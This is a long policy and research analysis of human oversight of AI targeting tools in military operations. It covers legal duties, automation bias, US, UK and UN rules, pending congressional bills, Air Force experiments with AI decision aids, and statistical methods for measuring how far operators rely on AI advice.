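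The duty of precaution concerns evidence that nobody has gathered yet. If a drone was free at noon, sending it over Building 114 may have been legally required, not just good practice. Of the three duties, precaution comes closest to requiring cognitive autonomy, because it obliges people to look beyond what the tool has shown them.

What is feasible depends partly on the time available. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. Officials who receive a warning of nuclear attack have less than 30 minutes because the missiles arrive within that time. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a suspect were short of time because their superiors expected approvals to keep up with the software. A commander can reasonably cite an inherent shortage as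 the reason for skipping a check, but a shortage that the commander created is much harder to excuse, at least if the target would still have been there the next day.

### How AI tools can weaken or support it

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that AI targeting tools are harmless because a human still decides. Drawing on reports about Israel's tools in Gaza, they argue that software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can narrow or even exclude human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias then weaken the remaining oversight.

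*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) applies the argument to civilian harm. Armed forces already used numbers to assess such harm before AI, including a cutoff for expected civilian deaths. An AI tool can produce such numbers faster and for many more strikes. Suppose the page on Building 114 gives an estimate of four civilian deaths and the cutoff is ten. The estimate may be wrong, since families had switched off the phones it was based on. Even if it is correct, whether four deaths are excessive depends on what destroying the building would achieve, and a commander who sees a number well below the cutoff may never consider that.

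The argument is plausible, but it rests on legal reasoning and reported practice, so it cannot show how much worse commanders reason with a tool than without one. Dorsey also describes AI as the next step in a longer trend towards quantified warfare.

Amoroso and colleagues add that an organisation can reward officers for deferring to the tool. Officers take the blame if they overrule it and are wrong, but can blame the machine if they accept bad advice. One Israeli source told +972 Magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. If so, training officers to resist automation bias would have worked against the incentives their commanders had set.

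They go further and argue that, since Lavender reportedly made mistakes in about 10 per cent of cases, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking impermissible targets and so breached the rules on distinction and proportionality. This argument seems too broad, because human analysts also make mistakes, and any force that strikes thousands of targets is virtually certain to hit some wrong ones. Their complaint about precaution is stronger. If longer checks would have caught many of the errors, the army had a duty to make them wherever it could.

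Better and faster information can also help forces meet the same duties, and Dorsey concedes that AI tools can help to protect civilians. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical target that is about to move. An analyst asks the tool for options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The tool shows that the available bomb has a larger blast radius and updates the estimate of civilian harm, so the commander and a military lawyer can weigh the extra risk against the target's escape. Without the tool, they might not have had a new estimate in time. By the same logic, a force that had software that could find the photograph of the flour queue, but did not use it, might fail to do everything feasible.

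This reply holds only if the tool is accurate about the things that matter to civilians. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow. Later versions are presumably better, but accuracy in recognising tanks does not show that a tool can recognise a school. Checking the output can also use up the time the software saved, as Amoroso and colleagues point out about nuclear warning.

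### What current rules say about targeting tools

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including a weapon whose own software points out possible targets to its gunner. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it does not cover tools that analyse intelligence or recommend targets, so the software that nominated Building 114 would fall outside it.

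The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited new threats and the lessons of the war against Iran, and gave autonomous mine-hunting and missile defence as examples. A revision could therefore relax the directive for weapons without extending it to targeting tools.

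The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. The Declaration covers decision aids. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Few official texts address automation bias so directly. However, the Declaration is not legally binding, and it does not mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice.

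A UN group of government experts has been negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons. Its November 2024 draft, which Dorsey quotes, describes them as systems that can select and engage a target "without intervention by a human user". The group has kept revising the draft, but its mandate covers only these weapons, so the talks exclude tools that leave the decision to a person. Separate UN exchanges in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, warns that armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

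British policy has a wider scope, since the Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles apply to all its AI, including targeting tools. They call for AI systems to have "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised throughout their lifecycles", and require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the systems and their outputs. But a staff could formally satisfy these principles and still leave an officer with only the tool's folder to read.

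By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises speed. It requires the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the subject. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists the new directive's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that systems should be reliable and controllable. This requirement applies to the machine, so meeting it does not ensure that the operator pays attention.

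### The bills before Congress

Both houses of Congress drafted rules on AI targeting for the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Just Security describes the Senate version as the more detailed. Its Section 1647 would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and targeting AI so that people can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force. This definition suits a weapon better than a targeting tool, because a targeting tool does not itself use force. Other provisions fit targeting tools well. They include training staff to question and override AI outputs, testing systems in realistic conditions and keeping a repository of incidents.

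The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026.

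In July, both chambers of Congress were about to vote on their versions. After the votes, negotiators write a compromise, which usually passes in December or January. Any of these provisions can change or disappear before it passes. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

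Just Security finds important gaps in the bills, none of which limits the pace of AI-assisted operations or states how much time, information and independence an operator needs. They require training but don't explain how it should counter over-reliance. A separate bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton comes closer to addressing deskilling, because it would make the Pentagon study how AI affects its personnel's performance and skills. Even if Congress passed all these bills, each military staff would still have to work out most of its daily procedure itself.

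### Separate validation and labels

Separate validation could work as follows in a targeting cell, the staff section that develops and checks targets. The validation team receives the coordinates of Building 114 and the claim that it stores ammunition, but not the score or the six photographs. It searches the archive, requests new imagery and writes down what it thinks the building is. The two teams compare their findings only after this, and an officer from neither team settles any disagreement.

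Validation takes analysts away from producing nominations. If two of the five analysts move to validation, they have a combined 960 minutes in an eight-hour shift, enough for 24 minutes on each of 40 nominations. The cell would have to either limit itself to 40 strikes per shift or reserve the full check for the most doubtful and dangerous cases. The validators should also report to someone who is not responsible for the number of targets, since otherwise every refusal counts against their superior.

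The US armed forces use red teams, groups that independently explore alternatives to a plan and consider how it looks to an adversary. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm gave red teams the task of preventing mistaken identification of targets. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes giving the job to AI, which would continuously test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The AI could catch inconsistencies that tired people miss, but not errors in a database it shares with the program that makes the recommendations. The authority to order new photographs of a target may therefore be the most useful power a human red team can have.

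Provenance labels matter most when a report passes from one office to another, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. A label that reads only "prepared with AI" would soon appear on nearly everything, and readers would learn little from it. It would be more useful to mark each important claim with its source, the date of the latest observation, whether software or a person drew the conclusion, and who checked it against the original. For Building 114, the entry might read "function inferred by software from six night images; nobody has checked it against daytime images". The software should prevent anyone from copying the claim into a standard report without its label.

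Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve AI systems' written reasoning and logs. These would help investigators, but a written explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask that the reasoning be faithful as well as readable. The War on the Rocks essay gives a reason to keep records of the human analysis too. After a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which would be impossible for a target nomination whose origin could not be traced.

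### Who may use the tool, and when

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published advice for commanders who use AI decision aids. It recommends training operators on what a system can and cannot do, and making those involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. It also recommends that whole units renew their certification regularly and share performance data with the people who test the software.

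This qualification should expire when the tool or the conditions of the war change. The examination should include both sound and wrong target nominations. There is still little evidence that such training improves decisions, as the comparison of West Point cadets with the public could not isolate its effect, but an examination would at least identify people who cannot do the task at all.

CSET also advises commanders to decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a tool. It warns that a tool that works well in one place may fail in another, for reasons such as unfamiliar conditions, skewed or scarce data, and questions about human behaviour that no data can settle. The division's order might allow the tool to nominate vehicles in open country, forbid it to nominate buildings in the town without a daytime image from the past week, and require tank recognition to be switched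 off in snow. Orders like these take little of an operator's time because the commander decides once for hundreds of cases.

A scheme from the National Defense University's INSS defines five levels of autonomy and names the form of human engagement that each requires. The targeting examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from INSS.

| Level | What the system does | Human engagement required | Example |
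|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Actively interpreting and validating outputs | Software collects all images of one site |
| 2. Advisory | Prioritises options and shapes courses of action | Questioning the assumptions and the model's logic | A tool ranks sixty buildings |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set limits | Structured intervention points and enforced reviews | A tool retasks a drone to follow a truck |
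| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Ethical limits and accountability built in beforehand | An air-defence system fires by itself at missiles |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Institutional control, prior validation and limits in doctrine | A swarm chooses its own targets across a region |

INSS argues that the danger grows when people become less engaged, not simply when autonomy increases. Its scheme does not fully reflect this, because a nominating tool belongs to level 2, where operators only have to question its assumptions, and enforced reviews begin at level 3. In the laboratory experiments, people often followed wrong advice even when nothing stopped them from questioning it. A targeting cell would probably do better to start enforced reviews at level 2. INSS's wider model allows for this, since it includes more human involvement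 for riskier missions, mandatory checkpoints at defined thresholds and decision logs that others can audit.

### Limits on tempo, and the case against them

The War on the Rocks essay calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be true only if one person made every decision in sequence. If fifty officers shared the work around the clock, each target could get 72 minutes. The number of strikes is therefore weak evidence of how carefully the targets were reviewed, unless one also knows how many people reviewed them and how much of the work they had done before the war.

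A targeting cell that wants to limit its tempo should measure reviewing time as well as the number of nominations, because staff can meet a quota by hurrying. For example, once a cell's five analysts had reviewed their 100 cases for the day, the tool would hold back new nominations, except urgent ones such as a launcher about to fire. The commander could lift the limit only by giving a written reason, so that investigators could later see who had decided to leave the analysts short of time, and why.

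On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan US House body that cannot pass laws, heard concerns about pace at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. None of the witnesses was a serving officer or a manufacturer, so the hearing was a poor test of the military objections to slowing down.

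Those objections are serious, because a mobile launcher may fire and move before a second reader approves the strike. At the start of a war, the enemy disperses its forces within hours, so a slow first day can mean a longer war with more deaths on both sides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the United States must "absolutely" stay ahead in AI and named targeting cycles among its advantages, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). A force that reviews every nomination for 24 minutes may lose to one that doesn't, in which case its reviews will have protected nobody.

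The War on the Rocks essay partly agrees. It concludes that Western forces cannot get the full military benefit of AI with their present form of oversight, and it recommends redesigning oversight around faster tools. But it also argues that restraint is a strategic asset because it holds alliances together. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also involved in secret ceasefire talks. A faster estimate of civilian deaths would not help the policy adviser judge the value of those talks.

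The case for speed is stronger for moving targets than for buildings, because a force can validate fixed sites in peacetime and, once war begins, check only whether anything has changed since. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day. The pace was much higher on the first day, but those were the targets that planners had had the longest time to examine. Striking the wrong target also hurts the attacking force. US commanders' staffs told the Pentagon's inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and take people away from their normal work to deal with the consequences.

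### Responsible-AI officers and incident records

CSET proposes that units appoint a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the officers who run military safety programmes. This person would share knowledge about the tools, report incidents to a higher authority and keep records of system flaws and user mistakes. Britain has senior officers for responsible AI in its main defence organisations, but they work at a higher level than a targeting cell.

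In the river town, such an officer might warn the shift that last night's software update had changed how the tool scores warehouses, then ask why refusals had fallen by half. The post's weakness is its low rank, because a captain who thinks the tool is failing has to tell a general in the middle of an offensive. The captain would have more authority if able to suspend one type of nomination until the next review and report to someone outside the division.

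Incident records need a wide definition of an incident. Just Security notes that the congressional proposals mostly target technical failures, and few require reports on civilian harm or on people's over-reliance on AI. If a tool correctly displays an outdated database entry and an officer believes it, the software has not failed, so under a narrow definition nobody would record the mistake. A useful record would contain what the tool advised, what the officer thought before and after seeing the advice, what evidence each used, and what the force later found. The records would also have to cover refused nominations that turned out to be sound. Officers will report their own near misses only if they trust that doing so won't end their careers, so a force may need to keep these records apart from disciplinary files, as aviation safety programmes often do.

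### Staff and funding since 2025

Official documents show what a force requires or what somebody has advised, but not what its officers do in practice. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) provided a rare check on the difference by reporting on the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but it had fully implemented none of the 11 by its deadline at the end of September 2025.

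Some of the early work closely resembled the measures proposed for AI. The Army reopened its red-team school in 2023. Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. The Army was also building a database of civilian-harm incidents and had finished three of the five development stages.

In February 2025 two senior officials proposed cutting back or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the services and commands acted as though he had. The Army stopped funding the database and the red-team instructors. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gave the commands expert support, lost many of its staff and leaders. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, almost a year before the war against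 Iran.

The inspector general concluded that the department might be unable to comply with its own policy, which federal law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The under secretary for policy did not agree that a plan was necessary. Critics thought the report too mild. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). An article in Just Security concludes from the report that the department is violating its policy and federal law, and mentions doubts about the inspector general's political independence.

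The programme's history shows a risk in any measure that depends on dedicated staff. The policy and the laws remained in force, but the people who carried them out left or moved to other work. A responsible-AI officer or a validation team could disappear in the same way. A software setting, such as a block on approving a building as a target without a recent image, might last longer because it needs no annual staff budget, although a commander in a hurry could have it switched off.

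The public knows even less about AI targeting than about this programme. In November 2026, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what legislators should ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Official answers may not be enough if they rely on what units report about themselves. The Pentagon tracked its civilian-harm plan with software where each command entered its own progress. One official told the inspectors that the entries were incomplete and inaccurate, while the Joint Staff said it had verified them. The inspectors could not get access to the software to check.

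## How a measure could be evaluated in exercises and in service

A force that wants better evidence than its units' own reports can test a measure in an exercise. The organisers decide what each building contains, and nobody dies if an operator approves a strike on the wrong one. The US Air Force has run exercises with AI decision aids. The published results show that crews can produce options much faster, but they don't show how often crews notice bad options.

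### What the DASH experiments measured

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of Air Force experiments held in Las Vegas since 2025. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the second sprint, in which six companies and a military team built tools to choose a weapon for an already identified target. Developers first watched crews work without help. The organisers then compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality.

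The tools were much faster, though the published figures disagree about how much. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites a general on the team that ran the sprint, who said the machine took about eight seconds and the crews 16 minutes, which makes the machine about 120 times faster. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes the programme's director as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. The general counted ten options from the machine and three from the crew, while the official release claims 30 times as many options. The figures may measure different things. For targeting, the relevant time includes a person's check of the option.

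Checking could take most of that time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew checking every solution from one tool as it appeared would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The Department of War mentions one case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 would be invalid. The general described a tool that chose an infrared weapon although the sky was cloudy. A trained operator should catch this mistake, but the Air Force has not published how many did.

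In the third sprint, also in 2025, American, British and Canadian operators used tools that drew up complete plans of attack. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an account from the US military's media service, reports that the tools needed less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The viability figures compare the best tool with typical human performance. The organisers observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). Operators who had arrived sceptical came to trust the tools more, which is an improvement only if they still catch the plans that would fail.

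In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, linking three kinds of tool that recommended possible actions against a target, ranked the means of carrying them out and added the supporting forces. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six in that time. But the team had also practised for a week while developers kept improving the tools, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects.

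Linking tools also lets their errors accumulate. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of software that inspects an object in 30 separate images and is right about each image 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake on 78.5 per cent of objects. On the same assumption, three linked tools that are each right 90 per cent of the time would all be right 73 per cent of the time. An evaluation therefore has to score the final decision as well as each tool.

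| Experiment | Task | Speed | Options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | Choosing a weapon | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | 10 against 3, or 30 times as many | Officially on a par with people; 70% valid in one case |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Drawing up a plan | Under 1 minute against about 19 | Several plans per problem | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, 2026 | Three linked tasks | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | More, with no figure given | Better in the second week, with no figure given |

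DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared before the analysis of MASH was finished. According to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force, the Air Force's AI doubled the number of problems people could address and tripled the number of solutions, without lowering quality. But average quality can stay the same even if operators approve every bad option, as long as the tool is about as accurate as they are.

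The Air Force also collected data on workload, including at another sprint described in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (September 2026). A research lead said good teamwork between people and machines can free an operator's mental resources. Operators might use those resources to check more carefully, but workload also falls when people stop checking.

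None of these published results tests independence of judgement. The second sprint included crews working without the tools, which is a useful baseline. A test of independence would also need some recommendations that the organisers know are wrong, a record of what operators thought before they saw the tool's recommendations, and two groups using the same tool under different procedures.

### Measuring reliance

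Suppose an exercise contains W wrong nominations and R right ones. An evaluation has to report the two basic measures: F, the share of the wrong nominations that operators follow, and J, the share of the right ones that they reject.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, F | Wrong nominations approved ÷ W |
| Right advice rejected, J | Right nominations refused ÷ R |
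| Unaided agreement with wrong advice, A | Wrong nominations that operators accept before seeing the advice ÷ W |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(1 − F) − z(J) |
| Threshold, c | −½ × [z(1 − F) + z(J)] |
| Time per case | Median minutes from opening a case to deciding it, plus the share decided very quickly |
| Sources opened | Share of cases in which the operator opened evidence outside the tool's folder |
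| Performance without the tool | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions on comparable cases with the tool off |

Operators may agree with the tool when it is wrong because its advice changed a correct judgement, or because they would have made the same error unaided. Suppose operators record a first judgement on 40 wrong nominations and accept 12 of them unaided, so A is 30 per cent. After seeing the advice, they keep those 12 judgements and switch to the wrong answer in 7 of the other 28 cases. F is then 19 out of 40, or 47.5 per cent, but the advice changed a correct judgement in only 7 of those 19 cases. A judge-first procedure might prevent some of the 7 switches, but preventing the other 12 errors would require better evidence or more skill.

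The formulas for sensitivity and threshold come from signal detection theory. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means operators are reluctant to refuse, and a negative c means they refuse readily. If a share is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total.

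Suppose a new procedure reduces F from 18 to 9 per cent. If J stays at 10 per cent, d′ rises from 2.2 to 2.6, so operators have become better at telling wrong nominations from right ones. But if J rises to about 20 per cent, d′ is still 2.2 and only c has changed, from 0.18 to −0.24. The operators have become more willing to refuse, which a commander could have achieved by ordering them to be stricter.

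The time an operator spends on a case and the sources she opens help to explain a result but cannot replace it. She may spend four minutes on a case because she is checking an archive or because she is answering the phone, and she may open a photograph without looking at it properly. These measures are most useful when analysts compare them for right and wrong nominations. If operators spend no longer on the wrong ones, they probably did not notice anything odd about them.

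### Why a target for overrides would fail

The override rate is the share of all nominations that operators refuse. If e is the share of nominations that are wrong, the override rate is

e × (1 − F) + (1 − e) × J

The override rate depends on the tool's accuracy as well as the operators' judgement. If 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, one team might refuse exactly those 10, while another refuses 1 wrong nomination and 9 right ones. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent. If a software update then halves the number of wrong nominations, the first team's rate should fall to 5 per cent, which headquarters might mistake for growing complacency.

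A required minimum refusal rate would make this worse. Staff who had to refuse at least 10 per cent of nominations could refuse duplicates and unimportant targets, or refuse a nomination in the morning and approve it in the afternoon with a corrected spelling. They could also ask for the tool to be set to let through more obviously bad nominations. A maximum rate would encourage them to approve doubtful cases near the end of the month. Any measure that affects promotion encourages similar tricks, so the main score should come from cases whose answers the staff cannot know in advance.

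### A trial of the judge-first procedure

A useful trial would compare teams that judge each case before seeing the tool's advice with teams that see the advice immediately. Organisers would first build cases with known answers, either from old cases where the facts later became known or by placing real trucks and supplies on a training ground and photographing them. Each case needs a folder from the tool, a larger archive and a way to request new evidence, which should arrive after a realistic delay.

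The wrong nominations should be wrong in different ways. Some would have a mistake in the folder, and others would resemble Building 114. Stadelmann and colleagues suggest two more types. In one, a pattern that used to indicate military activity now comes from civilian deliveries. In the other, activity changes so slowly that the tool never flags it. The second type would let the trial measure omission errors, which organisers would score separately as the share of unflagged targets and protected sites that each team found for itself.

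Before the trial, specialists should confirm that somebody with access to the archive could solve each case. Organisers should then group teams by experience and, within each group, randomly assign whole teams to one of the two procedures. Assigning individuals would be simpler, but colleagues would discuss the cases and copy each other's habits. Every team should have the same software, training and total time, because extra time could explain a better result from the judge-first teams.

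The exercise should run at the tempo the force expects in war. At 2.4 minutes per case, a person can decide 200 cases in an eight-hour shift. Cases should arrive unevenly, with a few urgent ones and a commander asking for results. If 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, each person will meet 10 seeded errors, scattered at random through the shift. Participants should know that the tool makes mistakes, but not how many or where.

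The main result would be F, based on the final decision. Organisers should score the first judgement separately, because in the laboratory wrong advice often undid much of what people had gained by judging first. Operators also need a third option, to ask for more evidence. Organisers might count such a request as avoiding a wrong strike for the moment, while recording the delay and the eventual decision. They should set these rules before the trial, and the people scoring the decisions should not know which procedure each team used.

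They should also decide in advance how much extra refusal is acceptable. If 5 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, reducing F from 18 to 9 per cent would prevent four or five wrongful approvals. If J rose by 5 percentage points, operators would hold back about 48 more sound nominations. The procedure would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful strike were more than about ten times as bad as a missed or delayed target. Commanders and lawyers have to make that judgement, and should do so before they know which answer would favour their preferred procedure.

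### How many people the trial needs

The trial has to be large enough to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Suppose F is 18 per cent with immediate advice and 9 per cent with the judge-first procedure, close to the rates that *What is Human in Judgment?* estimated for the public and the cadets. Those rates describe different people, so a change of procedure might achieve less. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of wrong-advice cases needed for each procedure is

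n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.18, p₂ is 0.09 and p is their average, 0.135. The result is about 225.

This would be enough if every decision came from a different person. But one officer's decisions tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide less information than ten by different officers. If each person judges ten wrong-advice cases and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the required number has to be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The trial then needs about 430 wrong-advice cases for each procedure, or 43 people with ten each. If the tool's advice is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, each person has to judge 200 cases to encounter ten wrong ones. Testing both procedures therefore requires 86 people and 17,200 decisions.

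Members of a team also make similar decisions, perhaps because their leader approves cases with little scrutiny. If teams have five members and the correlation between decisions by different members is only 0.02, the multiplier rises from 1.9 to 2.7, and each procedure needs 13 teams, or 65 people. A trial that assigned teams at random but ignored this correlation would be too small.

Recruiting more people is a better way to shorten the sessions than making more of the advice wrong. With two wrong nominations in 40 cases each, the trial would need about 124 people for each procedure, but fewer decisions in total. If 25 per cent of the advice were wrong, each person would meet ten errors in 40 cases and finish in about an hour and a half. But participants would soon learn to distrust the tool, and the result might not apply to a tool that rarely fails.

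Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 18 to 14 per cent would require about 250 people per procedure, each reviewing ten wrong nominations. A trial with 43 people per procedure could easily miss it, so a "not statistically significant" result would not show that the procedure was useless.

Even a trial that establishes the benefit may leave it uncertain how many sound nominations are lost. Each procedure would include 8,170 decisions on right advice, but these would come from only 43 people. If J is about 10 per cent and the correlation within each person is again 0.1, the margin of error on the difference between the procedures is about 4 percentage points in either direction, or nearly 40 sound nominations in every 1,000. Recruiting more people would narrow this margin much faster than giving each person more cases.

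### Checking decisions in service

An exercise shows whether a measure can work, but a force needs data from service to learn whether it still works after six months of war. CSET considers continuous evaluation essential for AI decision aids and recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation teams at its combatant commands. These teams could also evaluate the people who use the tools.

A force with several targeting cells could introduce the measure in random order, for instance in two of six cells each month. Analysts could then compare cells that had adopted it with those that had not, under the same commander and in the same phase of the war. This would be more informative than the captain's comparison with the previous week at MASH. Six cells are still very few, and a battle in one sector could distort the result.

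Blind re-analysis can provide the missing answers. Each month, evaluators draw a random sample of approved and refused nominations. A second team receives the coordinates and the claim about each target, but not the tool's score, the first team's decision or any sign of whether a strike took place. It has more time than the first team and may search every archive. It first judges each case using only the evidence available on the day of the decision, to show whether the first team could have reached a better judgement. It then adds later evidence to get the best estimate of what was there.

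Suppose operators approved 900 of 1,000 nominations and refused 100. The second team examines 90 approvals and finds 3 wrong, which suggests about 30 wrong approvals among the 900. It also examines 50 refusals and finds 20 correct, which suggests about 40 correct refusals among the 100. The tool therefore made about 70 wrong nominations, and operators approved about 30 of them, so F is about 43 per cent. Operators also refused about 60 of roughly 930 sound nominations, so J is about 6 per cent. Calculating either figure requires examining refusals as well as approvals.

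These estimates are very uncertain. Finding 3 errors in 90 is compatible with a true rate from 0.7 to 9.4 per cent, which would put F between about 13 and 68 per cent. A force would have to combine several months of samples before drawing conclusions. It could examine more of the riskiest approvals, such as those that took only seconds, as long as analysts gave these cases less weight in the overall estimate.

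A second team can also be wrong. At Minab, a second team might have trusted the same outdated database entry as everyone else. Evaluators should therefore obtain new images for at least some cases, and ask a third team to repeat some of the work. If two blind teams often disagree with each other, their disagreement with the original operators is weak evidence that the operators made a mistake.

Log audits cost less and can cover every decision. Besides what an incident record would contain, the software should log when it displayed its advice, when the operator decided and which version of the tool was running. Auditors can then look for approvals within seconds, identical written reasons or a decline in checking towards the end of a shift. CSET warns that people may cross-check less because they believe the AI has already done it. If operators opened outside evidence in 30 per cent of cases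 in January and 10 per cent in June, they may be making this assumption, or they may have learned where checking is useful. Auditors need blind re-analysis to tell which.

Logs can also reveal distrust. The War Zone recounts a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A log would record when and how often users switch a tool off, but not a conversation across the desk or a check on paper. Staff who know that auditors count opened files will also open more of them.

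Near-miss reports describe how an error got through and who stopped it, which logs often don't show. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it also rises when people become more willing to report. Blind re-analysis can help to interpret that number by giving an estimate of the share of near misses that staff report. If the second team finds ten wrong nominations that somebody stopped late, and staff had reported only two of them, the reporting rate is about one in five. The reports are also a good source of realistic errors to use in the next exercise.

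Periodic tests without the tool can detect deskilling. Operators would take the first test before the tool arrives and another every few months, each time judging cases of similar difficulty with known answers. An operator who scores 30 out of 40 could have a true accuracy anywhere between 59 and 87 per cent, so a unit's average is more useful than one person's score on a single test. If scores fall, evaluators could offer a reward for correct answers in part of the next test. A quick recovery would suggest that the operators still had the skill but had been making less effort.

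### Uncertain answers, secrecy and the risks of testing

Some cases will never have a clear answer, because the building may be rubble or the enemy may control the area. Evaluators should report a range rather than leave these cases out, since otherwise the results will mostly describe places that were easy to investigate. If the second team could not decide on 9 of the 90 approvals in the example, the number wrong would be between 3 and 12, or between 30 and 120 among all 900. Evaluators should also keep the original judgements, because soldiers may reach the site months later and learn what was there. Visiting a random sample of such sites would be better than visiting only those that caused a scandal.

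Secrecy makes outside checking difficult, but exercises need less secrecy than wars. The third DASH sprint took place at an unclassified site, and its organisers kept classification low so that allies could take part. Organisers of a trial with invented targets could publish its method, sample size and all its results. For tools in service, cleared inspectors could receive the evaluation plan before the data arrive and then check that the force reports what it promised to measure. An enemy would learn little from F and J for the whole force, but a great deal from knowing which kinds of decoy fool the tool.

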